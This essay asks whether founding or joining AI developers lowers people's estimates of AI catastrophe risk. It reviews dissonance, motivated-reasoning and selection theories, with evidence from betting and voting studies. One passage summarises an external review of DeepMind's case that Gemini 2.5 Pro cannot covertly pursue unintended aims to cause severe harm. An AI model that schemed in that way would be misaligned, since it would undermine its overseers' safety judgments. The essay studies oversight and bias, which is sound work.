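# How committing to build advanced AI may bias developers' own risk estimates

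## The claim and what it would take to test it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also judge how dangerous those systems are. They test new models, write up the harm they could do, and decide whether to release them. The possible harms range from cyberattacks to loss of human control over AI and, at the extreme, human extinction. By the time a company makes such a judgment, it has usually raised money, hired staff and told the public what it intends to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent inspection of these companies, calls this a structural conflict of interest because the firms pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release.

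The claim is that after a person or company commits to building advanced AI, their estimate of the danger falls for reasons other than new evidence. This is a stronger claim than that they have a conflict of interest, which can affect what people say or do without changing what they believe. If the claim is true, the people with the most say over a dangerous technology may sincerely underrate the danger, and asking them to be honest would not help.

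### Terms and an everyday example

Suppose a couple is thinking of buying a house by a river. On Monday they put the chance of a flood in the next ten years at 10 percent. On Tuesday they sign the contract and pay a nonrefundable deposit. On Friday, having learned nothing new about the river, they put the chance at 4 percent.

A commitment is a step towards a course of action that is hard to reverse, such as signing the contract, founding an AI company or announcing a product. A risk estimate, such as each of the couple's two figures, is a judgment, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

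Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Under the standard definition, from A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), 30 percent of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability occur in the long run. A bias is an error that repeatedly goes in the same direction. A couple who guess too high for one house and too low for the next are inaccurate, but not biased. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) uses a definition in which human thinking reliably produces pictures of the world that are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality".

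The drop from 10 to 4 percent does not by itself show that the couple now underestimate the risk from the river. The true chance may be 4 percent, in which case signing the contract moved them to the right answer for a bad reason. To establish a harmful bias, someone has to show that the commitment changed the estimate and also that it made the estimate less accurate, which is much harder to show.

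A developer's risk estimate could be biased downward even if it doesn't sound low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have in interviews put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent, while their companies continue to build AI. The same paper cites an estimate of about 10 percent by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord, who does not build AI. Commitment therefore does not push every developer's estimate close to zero, but it could still have lowered these three men's estimates, and a comparison with Ord's cannot rule that out.

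### Four explanations for a low estimate

When a developer does give a lower figure than its critics, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Commitment changed the belief: founders and staff came to see less danger because they had staked money, careers and reputation on the work.
- Optimists were the ones who joined: people who saw grave danger stayed away, so those inside saw little of it from the start.
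- The developer knows more: staff have seen test results and safeguards that outsiders have not, and this evidence justifies a lower figure.
- The public figure differs from the private belief: people inside think the danger greater than the company admits.

The claim is only that committing to build advanced AI changes developers' beliefs about its risks, and psychologists have several theories of why this would happen. When optimists are more likely to become developers, that is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them. The four explanations can also operate together.

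Comparing people's risk estimates before and after they join a developer would help show whether commitment changes their beliefs or whether those who join already think the risk is low. Their estimates would fall after joining in the first case and stay low in the second. To test whether developers give lower estimates because they know more, researchers could ask outsiders for new estimates after showing them the developers' confidential evidence. If the outsiders' estimates fall to the developers' level, the evidence explains the gap. If developers' public estimates differ from their private beliefs, anonymous surveys and internal documents should reveal the difference.

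There is little doubt that developers know more than the public. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former staff of AI companies, states that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how good the protective measures are and how large the various risks are. The letter also cites strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and broad confidentiality agreements. Under these conditions, a developer's published risk estimate could differ greatly from what it privately believes.

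*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These employees have inside knowledge and have committed their careers to building AI, yet they are alarmed, which counts against any simple version of the claim. Several employees at leading AI companies also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. One would expect this if the most committed people made the lowest risk estimates, but also if optimists rise to the top or if the staff who talk to reporters are more worried than their colleagues. Some senior people also warn in public. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment research as writing that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

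### Why a forecaster's usual test fails

Weather forecasters can check whether they are biased because they have many outcomes to compare with their forecasts. If they give a 30 percent chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 60 of them. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is no similar series of outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The review treats its arrival as a one-time event with no resolved forecasts, and adds that a forecaster who does well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. It cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about when such AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from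 those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and a critic puts it at 20 percent. Over a hundred independent cases, the developer would expect two catastrophes and the critic twenty, so a count would settle the dispute. A single case that ends well is hardly any evidence, because the developer gave that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the critic gave it 0.80, a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1 in the developer's favour. A catastrophe would favour the critic by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

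People also have less incentive to forecast accurately when the question is human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats a warning that users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points, can safely predict that humanity will survive, because the points will not matter if everybody dies.

### Substitutes for a track record

Researchers can still test parts of the claim by comparing estimates before and after a commitment, randomly assigning people to a side, having outsiders review a developer's reasoning, or scoring forecasts of nearer events.

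A before-and-after comparison requires a risk estimate recorded before someone joins a developer. Joe Carlsmith published one as he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and considered himself substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the company's typical leader or employee. He warned that working there could distort his views, through like-minded colleagues and shares in the firm. He also left open the possibility that he might learn something that brought his views closer to his new colleagues'. That is reasonable, but it shows the weakness of the method. A lower estimate from Carlsmith in three years would fit the claim, but he would also have seen confidential evidence by then,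 which could explain the change.

Asking people whether they feel biased can't settle whether they are. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares has almost no effect on their judgment, and named social surroundings and a secure, high-status job among the real pressures. Another commenter replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence of its absence.

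Random assignment addresses both selection and private knowledge, because chance decides who is on which side and everyone sees the same material. Researchers can't randomly assign people to found AI companies, but psychologists have run a similar experiment with expert witnesses. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) describes how Murrie and colleagues gave forensic experts the same offender's file, telling some that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had. The experts believed the case was real. Those working for the prosecution scored the offender as more dangerous than those working for the defence did, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations, a large gap.

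Neal then found selection in the same profession. Of 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty, 18 would take capital cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. They opposed capital punishment more strongly than the 140 who would work for any of the three. None would work only for the prosecution. Taking a side can therefore change judgments in a field where people also choose sides to suit their views, so evidence for one explanation does not rule out the other.

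A newer experiment had less clear-cut results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly assigned 159 people with training in the field to be told that the defence, a lawyer on the prosecution's side or the court had retained them to assess a witness's credibility. The groups' ratings did not differ, but people on the defence side put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the witness. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants, so they may have missed a modest difference in the ratings. If the pattern is real, bias can affect which evidence people emphasise without changing their final estimate, and a reader who checks only a developer's final figure would miss it.

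Outside reviewers can test a developer's argument directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The case rested partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found little evidence for this premise and offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of runaway orders. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion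 threshold for severe financial harm. The review shows that the developer's argument had gaps, but it cannot show whether bias caused them, since haste or simple mistakes can also leave gaps.

Forecasts of nearer events can at least be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates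 of long-run risk, so a good short-term record is not yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of catastrophe over another's. The superforecasters' errors also show that people detached from a project can still misjudge it, so outsiders' estimates are an imperfect standard for judging developers' estimates.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a way to get feedback sooner. Under their "reciprocal scoring", organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams learn within days how close they came, even on a question about 2050. Karger and colleagues warn that these scores are imperfect stand-ins for accuracy. This is a serious drawback for testing the present claim, because forecasters who all share a bias could predict one another very well.

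### Critch's list of biases

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, applied findings of this sort to AI developers in 2018. He was drafting what became Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020), and included an overview of biases that he expected to impair judgments of AI risk. Many well-known psychology experiments had recently failed to replicate, so he chose effects that he thought had held up. A prospective coauthor worried that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science and asked him to remove the passage. Critch cut it, but the coauthor left the project anyway. Critch published the excerpt some time after May 2023, when a public statement on extinction risk from AI had led more people to take the subject seriously, and wrote that he probably should have put it back.

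ARCHES deals with "prepotent" AI, meaning a system that, once deployed, would transform the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, without humanity being able to stop it. Critch argued that without a mature science to guide them, developers would fall back on intuition and could make two mistakes. They might not realise that their system was prepotent, which he linked to the illusion of control (expecting more personal success than the odds warrant) and scope insensitivity (the failure of intuitive judgments to keep pace with the size of the stakes). Or they might recognise the system's power but overestimate its alignment with human survival. He linked this second mistake to the same two biases and three more: escalation of commitment (putting more into a course of action after signs that it is failing), the mere-exposure effect (coming to like a thing through repeated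 contact with it), and optimism bias (believing that one is less at risk than one's peers).

He singled out software teams because a 2000 study by Keil and colleagues suggested that they were especially prone to persist with failed approaches. He feared that an AI team with a powerful system that proved hard to align might keep pursuing the same design when it should switch to a safer one.

Only escalation, of the five biases, depends on a prior commitment, and it concerns what people do more than what they believe. A team can continue a project while seeing its dangers clearly. Exposure to a system tends to accompany commitment because it grows with the time spent building the system. The other three biases could mislead a developer who had made no commitment. Critch noted that scope insensitivity can raise a risk estimate as well as lower it. Motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence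 so that it supports a conclusion one wants, comes closest to the claim but is not on his list.

Roy-Stang and Davies later compiled a longer catalogue of biases, building on an earlier one by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They chose the biases partly because they seemed relevant to AI, and they propose experiments to test whether these affect developers, safety researchers and policymakers as predicted.

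## Theories of why commitment would lower a risk estimate

Psychologists have described several ways that making a choice, or wanting to make it, could change a person's beliefs. Their theories differ on when the change begins and who is most prone to it. According to a separate argument, related to auction theory, developers could end up with low risk estimates even if none of them is biased.

### Dissonance and self-justification

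Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, proposed in 1957 that contradictory thoughts cause an unpleasant tension, cognitive dissonance, which people relieve by changing one of the thoughts. The couple who bought the house by the river might think "we are sensible people" and "we have bought a house that may flood". With their deposit already spent, they can relieve the tension by coming to believe that a flood is unlikely. Because the choice causes the tension, their estimate of the risk should fall only after they have chosen. Brownstein (2003), in *The Effects of Coherence-Based Reasoning on Betting Decisions*, quotes Festinger's view that the period before a decision involves no "systematic, biasing re-evaluation of alternatives".

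Later experiments narrowed the theory. Kunda (1990) reviewed them in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and concluded that people who act against their attitudes change those attitudes only if they chose freely and could have foreseen the harm. Their attitudes also don't change if they get some other chance to feel good about themselves, which suggests that the change serves to protect their self-image. An AI founder who knew the warnings and went ahead fits these conditions well, and better than an engineer who ended up in AI because a developer bought their employer.

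The changes in these experiments were modest. In a 1959 study, Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a dull task as very enjoyable. The participants' ratings of the task rose from −0.45 to 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, well short of what they had said aloud. If developers respond in the same way, dissonance would lower their risk estimates somewhat without bringing them near zero.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people can change their attitudes without feeling any tension, because they infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. A developer might reason, "I am building this, so I must think it is safe enough." Kunda reports evidence that this explanation is incomplete, since people who take a tranquilliser that blocks the physical arousal that comes with tension do not change their attitudes.

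Barry Staw, an organisational researcher, applied the same idea to failing projects and tested it in a 1976 investment experiment. According to his self-justification theory, people responsible for a failing decision put more into it because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. The effect should appear after bad news, and mainly in whoever made the original decision, so a new chief executive who inherits a troubled AI project should find it easier to stop than its founder would. Staw's theory is mainly about how people spend money, but someone who has to justify carrying on also has a reason to play down the danger.

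### From whether to how

Peter Gollwitzer, a German psychologist, also expects the change to follow the decision, but he thinks it is useful. His *Action Phases and Mind-Sets* (1990) divides the pursuit of a goal into choosing it, planning how to reach it, acting, and judging the result. People need an accurate picture while they are choosing, but afterward they need to persist. *Mindset Theory* (Gollwitzer and Keller, 2016) describes people who are still choosing as open-minded and even-handed. Once they have chosen, they are optimistic about success, give more weight to advantages than to drawbacks, and ignore peripheral information. A developer's risk estimate should therefore drop once the developer has decided to build and begins planning how to do it.

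Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, tested this with 81 students. Some weighed up an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to end a relationship. The others planned when, where and how to carry out a project they had already decided on. All of them then rated how likely they and an average student were to suffer five misfortunes, including divorce, a car accident and a mugging. The planners rated their own risk lower, relative to the average student's, than the deliberators did, though their projects generally had nothing to do with these dangers.

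Gollwitzer and Keller report that the difference was larger for dangers people think they can control, such as developing a drinking problem, than for catching the flu. If the same is true of AI, developers are likely to be most optimistic about the dangers they expect their own safeguards to handle.

These experiments support the theory only in part. The students were randomly assigned to think about either an open question or a settled one, but they did not make a decision in the laboratory. The planners' boldness was also not always a mistake. In a game where each pump made a balloon more valuable but might burst it, planners pumped about eight more times per balloon than deliberators and earned more money. In a set of hypothetical gambles, planning made women choose the riskier option more often and men less often, which the simple theory does not explain.

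The theory also suggests that asking a developer to reconsider its estimate could strengthen its commitment. When Nenkov and Gollwitzer asked people who had already set a goal to weigh its pros and cons again, they became more committed. The same exercise made undecided people less inclined to go ahead. Setbacks may instead weaken commitment. In a study of more than 200 first-year students at a Swiss university, those who had serious doubts early on, of the kind that arise when a goal proves harder than expected, completed fewer courses and dropped out sooner. Staw's account predicts more persistence after a setback, so the two theories predict different responses to a safety failure at a developer.

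### Changes before the choice

Brownstein draws on constraint satisfaction theory, in which beliefs start to shift while a person is still deciding. The theory models thinking as a network of ideas, each with an activation level that reflects how believable it currently seems. Ideas that fit together raise each other's levels, and ideas that conflict lower each other's.

Suppose the couple by the river first notice that they like the garden, which makes buying the house seem a better idea. The belief that a flood is unlikely fits with buying, so they find it easier to accept, and they find the surveyor's warning harder to accept. Both changes make buying look even better, and the cycle repeats. The couple can end up with beliefs that all favour buying, even though they have signed nothing and felt no discomfort.

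Bolstering means favouring an option because one has chosen it or is leaning towards it. Under constraint satisfaction theory, it can happen even to people who do not expect to make a choice. The theory also predicts that bolstering should be stronger when a decision matters more, because people think about it for longer, and stronger in experts, because their ideas are more tightly linked. Brownstein found all three patterns in experiments with simulated horse races.

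If the theory applies to AI developers, comparing their estimates just before and just after a company's founding could miss most of the effect. Someone who has been leaning towards starting an AI company for a year may have talked themselves into a lower estimate long before founding it, and expertise would not prevent this.

### Wanting a conclusion

Ziva Kunda gives a broader account, in which people reason to be accurate, to reach a particular conclusion, or both. When they want a particular conclusion, they search their memory for facts and rules that support it and try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that the search was one-sided. If they can't build a plausible case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

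In one of her studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, since men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to reject a caffeine study rated its methods as weaker than other readers did, but still recognised which parts of the method were better.

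On this view, the bias begins when a person starts to want the conclusion, which may be long before or after any commitment. It can affect investors and employees with shares as well as founders. It can also push critics toward higher risk estimates if their reputations depend on AI being dangerous. Kunda treats cognitive dissonance as a special case in which people want to conclude "I am not a fool".

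In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) suggest that the bias is probably stronger when a belief is more central to someone's identity, though they say this needs more testing. If so, people who have built their lives around AI would be more prone to the bias than people who only own stock. The review also lists as unsolved the problem of distinguishing motivated reasoning from other causes of biased judgment. For example, two people who start with different beliefs can disagree about the quality of the same study even if neither wants a particular answer.

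### Can small biases add up?

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher who previously studied the brain basis of cognitive biases, argues that small biases compound on questions as complicated as AI risk. Someone forming a view has to frame the question, choose what to read, judge how convincing it is, and later remember it. A slight bias at each stage carries over to the next. The people they trust formed their views the same way, which adds further bias.

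The least familiar theory is that a risk estimate depends on how the question is framed. Herd compares estimates by Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares. In 2022, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps that must all occur for AI to cause a disaster and got about 5 percent. Soares listed conditions that must all hold for humanity to avoid a disaster and put the risk above 90 percent. The arithmetic tends to favour the default, meaning the outcome that follows if any condition fails. Six independent steps with a 60 percent chance each have a 4.7 percent chance of all occurring, so the risk of disaster is 4.7 percent if disaster requires all six and 95.3 percent if safety does.

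Herd quantifies the stages using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10 percent risk has odds of 1 to 9. For a person who reads both sides but is attached to a favourite framing, he multiplies the odds of the favoured belief by 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it. He applies the same four factors again for social influence. The product is about 2.9, which he reduces to 2.3 because the biases will not all push in the same direction. That would turn a true risk of 10 percent into an estimate of 4.6 percent. For his "typical thinker", who is much less careful about what to read, the final factor is 6.6, which would lower the estimate to 1.7 percent.

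Several inputs are guesses. Herd found no usable measurements for framing and set the social factors roughly equal to the individual ones. The factor of 1.12 is better grounded because it comes from studies in which people typically rated congenial evidence 8 to 16 percent more highly. Using only the careful reader's individual factors for choosing, judging and remembering evidence gives a product of 1.36, which lowers the 10 percent risk estimate to 7.6 percent.

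The conversion is also flawed, because rating an argument 12 percent more highly does not multiply the final odds by 1.12. The shift depends on how strong the case on each side is. If each side's case would by itself double the odds in its favor, giving one side 12 percent more weight shifts the odds by a factor of 2 to the power 0.12, or 1.09. If each case would multiply the odds by 100, the same extra weight shifts them by a factor of 1.74. Herd's figure could therefore be too low for a subject like AI risk, where both sides have long and elaborate arguments.

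The typical thinker's result depends heavily on a factor of 1.9 for choosing evidence, which comes from research on how much more often people choose to read material that agrees with them. But reading twice as many articles on one side need not double the odds, and might hardly change them if the articles repeat one another. Some stages may also overlap. People remember other arguments while judging one, so an experiment on judgment may include part of the memory bias.

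Herd calls his figures very rough and acknowledges that bias can push in more than one direction. His argument makes it plausible that modest biases could produce a large error, but it applies equally to a critic who started out convinced of doom, so it gives no reason to think that developers are further from the truth than their opponents.

### Low estimates without biased people

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits but did not. Austin may have talked himself into his low estimate, or he may have been the one who released them because his estimate was already low.

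*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mathematically analyses a situation in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each wants only what is best for all. Their estimates of the step's value contain random errors, as likely to be too high as too low. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead, so the most optimistic person decides for the group. The more people who could take a harmful step, the more likely it is that one of them will. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

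The same reasoning applies to risk estimates. Suppose the true risk of an AI project is 10 percent, five developers estimate it independently, and each builds only if its estimate is under 5 percent. Their errors are easiest to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit, and adding a fixed amount to them always multiplies the odds by the same factor. If each developer's error in log-odds is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, about two-thirds of estimates lie between 4 and 23 percent.

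1. The true risk has odds of 1/9, and the logarithm of 1/9 is −2.20.
2. The 5 percent limit has odds of 1/19, and the logarithm of 1/19 is −2.94.
3. A developer builds if its error is below −2.94 − (−2.20), or about −0.75. A normal error with standard deviation 1 is that low about 23 percent of the time.
4. The chance that none of the five builds is 0.7725 multiplied by itself five times, or 27.5 percent. At least one therefore builds 72.5 percent of the time.
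5. Among errors below −0.75, the average is −1.33. The average estimate of those who build is therefore −2.20 − 1.33 = −3.52 after rounding. This corresponds to odds of 0.0295 and a probability of about 2.9 percent.

By the same method, the developers who decline to build have an average estimate of about 14 percent. Nobody in the example changed their mind, and the errors across all five developers average zero. But an observer who compared the builders' 3 percent with the abstainers' 14 might wrongly conclude that building had warped the builders' judgment.

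Selection still leaves the builders' estimates too low, so anyone worried about who controls a dangerous technology has reason to worry about it too, though it calls for a different correction than commitment does. Bostrom and colleagues advise people deciding whether to go ahead to estimate the value of doing so on the assumption that they are the most optimistic of everyone who could, and to act only if it still looks worthwhile.

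The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 0.5, each developer has only a 7 percent chance of building, so at least one of five builds 30 percent of the time, and the builders' average estimate is 4.1 percent. If all five made the same error because they relied on the same mistaken research, the chance that anyone builds would fall from 72.5 to 23 percent, but if one built, all five would.

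The 5 percent rule is also too simple to describe real companies. Altman, Amodei and Musk have publicly given higher figures and are building anyway. A developer may accept a high risk because it expects large benefits or thinks a rival would otherwise build the same thing. Selection would then favour people who think well of the venture overall, and their risk estimates might be only slightly lower than other people's.

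Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that society often limits the problem. For example, a researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does little damage because later trials test for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI belongs to all three categories. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the case for restraint, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support it. Even if acting alone usually turns out well, the people who act would still tend to be those who saw the least danger.

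Commitment and selection lead to different predictions, set out below, though confidential evidence could also lower an estimate after someone joins a developer.

| What to compare | If commitment changes beliefs | If there is only selection |
|---|---|---|
| One person's estimates before and after joining a developer | They fall, perhaps from when the person starts leaning towards joining | They are low beforehand and stay about the same |
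| People put on a side by chance | Those on the developer's side give lower estimates | Both sides give similar estimates |
| Estimates from people who turn down a job at a developer | They may rise after the refusal | They were already high before it |
| Founders and the successors who inherit their projects | Founders see less danger, especially after a failure | They differ only if they already differed before joining |
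| Estimates of unrelated personal risks | They may fall once planning begins | They do not change |
| Small and large groups of potential developers | Group size makes no difference to a person's estimate | The lowest estimate tends to be further below the truth in a large group |

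## Bettors and voters questioned before and after they commit

Betting and voting are small commitments, but many people make them at a known moment, so researchers can question people just before and after. At racetracks, people were more confident just after betting than just before. Studies of voters come closer to showing that the commitment caused the change, but they measure opinions of politicians rather than estimates of risk.

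### Horse races and fairground games

In the classic study, as Brownstein describes it, Knox and Inkster (1968) asked people at a racetrack to rate the chance that their horse would win. Some were about to place a win bet, which pays only if the horse comes first, and others had just placed one. Those who had just bet were more optimistic. Bettors learn nothing about the horse by buying a ticket, so the purchase gave them no reason to rate its chances higher. Dissonance theory predicts this increase in optimism after betting.

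*Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) describes interviews with visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition, conducted just before or just after they agreed to play games of pure chance. It reports strong support for Knox and Inkster's reasoning. Skill cannot justify extra confidence in these games, whereas a racegoer can claim to know something about horses. Some later experiments with chance games, however, did not find the effect.

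Festinger also expected more important choices to cause more dissonance. *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance* (Stevick, Martin and Showalter, 1991) tested this at a racetrack in Charleston, West Virginia, where 129 bettors recorded their confidence shortly before or immediately after placing a bet of less or more than $5. Bettors were again more confident after betting, but the size of the bet was not significantly related to confidence.

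That result is weak evidence that stakes don't matter. If the bettors split about evenly between small and large bets, a study of this size would probably detect a difference of half a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one. People who feel sure of a horse should also bet more on it, even without dissonance, and the researchers did not detect that either. But Brownstein's simulated races did show more bolstering when more was at stake. All these stakes are far smaller than those of a founder whose career and fortune depend on one company, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be for founders.

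### What the racetrack comparisons leave open

Because the racetrack researchers questioned different people before and after the bet, some of the difference in confidence could come from doubters leaving the queue. Suppose 100 people are waiting to bet. Eighty give their horse a 30 percent chance and twenty give theirs a 10 percent chance, for an average of 26 percent. If all twenty doubters leave, the average among those who bet is 30 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. If only five leave, the average is 26.8 percent. Few people probably leave just before betting, so this could explain a small gap but is unlikely to explain a large one.

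Bettors may also have overstated their confidence to the interviewer. Someone who has just paid for a ticket may not want to admit to a stranger that the horse is a poor choice.

Brownstein had each participant rate every horse three times before betting and once afterward, which avoided comparing different people. Ratings of the chosen horse rose before the bet and again immediately after it. The first rise is harder to interpret because people's ratings fluctuate, and they are likely to bet on a horse they have recently started rating higher. Some increase before the bet would therefore appear even if nobody were defending a choice.

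Confidence ratings also can't be read as probabilities, because one person may call a 20 percent chance "good" while another reserves the word for 60 percent. Every horse race has a result, so if bettors had given percentages, researchers could have checked whether they were better calibrated before or after betting. Tracks keep part of the money staked, so bettors as a group lose. This suggests that those who expect a profit are too hopeful even before they bet, so their accuracy probably fell as their confidence rose.

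Learning the result can also undo some of the optimism. When Brownstein's participants learned which horse had won, they lowered their ratings of how likely the losing horses had been to win, including the ones they had bet on.

### Voters before and after an election

Beasley and Joslyn made a similar comparison using surveys from American presidential elections. Compared with people who did not report voting, those who did rated the two candidates further apart after the election than before. Anderson and colleagues found that people who voted for the governing party in the 1997 British election took a more favourable view of the economy's past performance after the election than before it. A view of the economy is closer to a risk estimate than a rating of a politician is, because it is a belief about the world.

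In *Correcting Mistakes*, Elinder (2009) argues that neither comparison shows that voting changed anyone's views. Suppose a woman says three weeks before an election that the economy has done badly, then reads better figures and votes for the government because of them. A survey after the election will find that her opinion of the economy has improved, but her vote resulted from that change rather than causing it.

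*Sticking with Your Vote* (Mullainathan and Washington, 2006) points to another problem with comparing voters and nonvoters. People with strong feelings about a candidate are more likely to vote, so voters would hold more extreme opinions than nonvoters even if voting didn't affect their opinions.

### The voting-age comparison

Mullainathan and Washington dealt with both problems by using the American voting age of 18. Of two people who supported Bill Clinton at the 1996 election, one aged 18 and the other 17, only the older could vote for him. By 1998 both had seen the same two years of his presidency. If voting leads people to defend their choice, the older one should think better of Clinton than the younger one, while among supporters of his opponent, Bob Dole, the older one should think worse of Clinton. The gap in opinion of Clinton between Democrats and everyone else should therefore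 be wider among those who were old enough to vote.

The researchers took 554 people aged 18 to 21 from national surveys in the six midterm election years from 1978 to 1998. Of these, 306 had been old enough to vote in the presidential election two years earlier and 248 had not. They rated their feelings toward the president from 0 to 100. In its simplest form, the model was:

rating = a + b × eligible + c × party + d × (eligible × party)

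"Eligible" is 1 for people who had been old enough to vote and 0 for those who had been too young. "Party" is 1 for people who share the president's party and 0 for everyone else. So c is the gap between the parties among people who had been too young to vote, and d is how much larger that gap is among those who had been old enough.

With controls for income, race, sex and other characteristics, the gap was about 9.9 points among ineligible people, and eligibility added about 9.9 more, doubling it to nearly 20 points. The estimate of the added gap is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points. *Sticking with Your Vote* (Washington and Mullainathan 2009), the published version of the study, reports a gap among eligible people two to three times the gap among ineligible people.

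Only 46 percent of people just old enough to vote did so. If eligibility affects opinions only through voting, the effect of voting is 9.9 divided by 0.46, or about 21 points. The gap among voters would then be about 31 points, roughly three times the gap among people who had been too young. Mullainathan and Washington's 2006 text puts the ratio at four, which is higher than these figures imply.

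Compared with people who had been too young to vote, those who had been old enough rated the president about 5 points lower if they were outside his party and nearly 5 points higher if they were in it. By analogy, publicly opposing an AI developer could raise a critic's risk estimate.

This design comes closer to showing cause than the racetrack studies do because strong supporters of a candidate can choose to vote but can't choose their date of birth. However, the older group might be more partisan simply because people become more partisan as they grow up. To check, Mullainathan and Washington compared people aged 20 and 21 with people aged 22 and 23, all of whom had been old enough to vote, and found no significant difference in the gap. They also found no significant difference between the original age groups in presidential election years, when both had been too young to vote for the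 sitting president four years earlier.

The older group was not significantly better informed or more interested in politics. This counts against another possible explanation, that campaigns target new voters, who then learn more about politics and interpret what they learn to suit their side.

The surveys recorded people's party and their opinion of the president at the same time, so their opinion could have influenced their choice of party. Someone who came to like Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election might have started calling themselves a Republican by 1982. Mullainathan and Washington therefore replaced each person's stated party with a prediction of how they would have voted, based on characteristics such as income, education and race. The gap was still 77 percent larger among people who had been old enough to vote.

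They also examined twelve more specific questions about the president. The extra gap went in the expected direction on eleven but was statistically significant on only four: two about approval and two about whether he was knowledgeable and a good leader. It was not significant on the question closest to a judgment of danger, which was whether the president made people afraid. The samples for these questions were smaller, so this result is only slight evidence against an effect on perceived danger.

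A second test used Senate elections, where turnout is about 67 percent in presidential years and 52 percent in other years. In 14,192 ratings by adults of all ages, people rated senators from their own party 8.9 points higher than other people did. The gap was 2.1 points wider for senators elected in presidential years. Dividing that increase by the 15-percentage-point difference in turnout gives a gap about 14 points wider for each person who votes, compared with 21 points in the age comparison.

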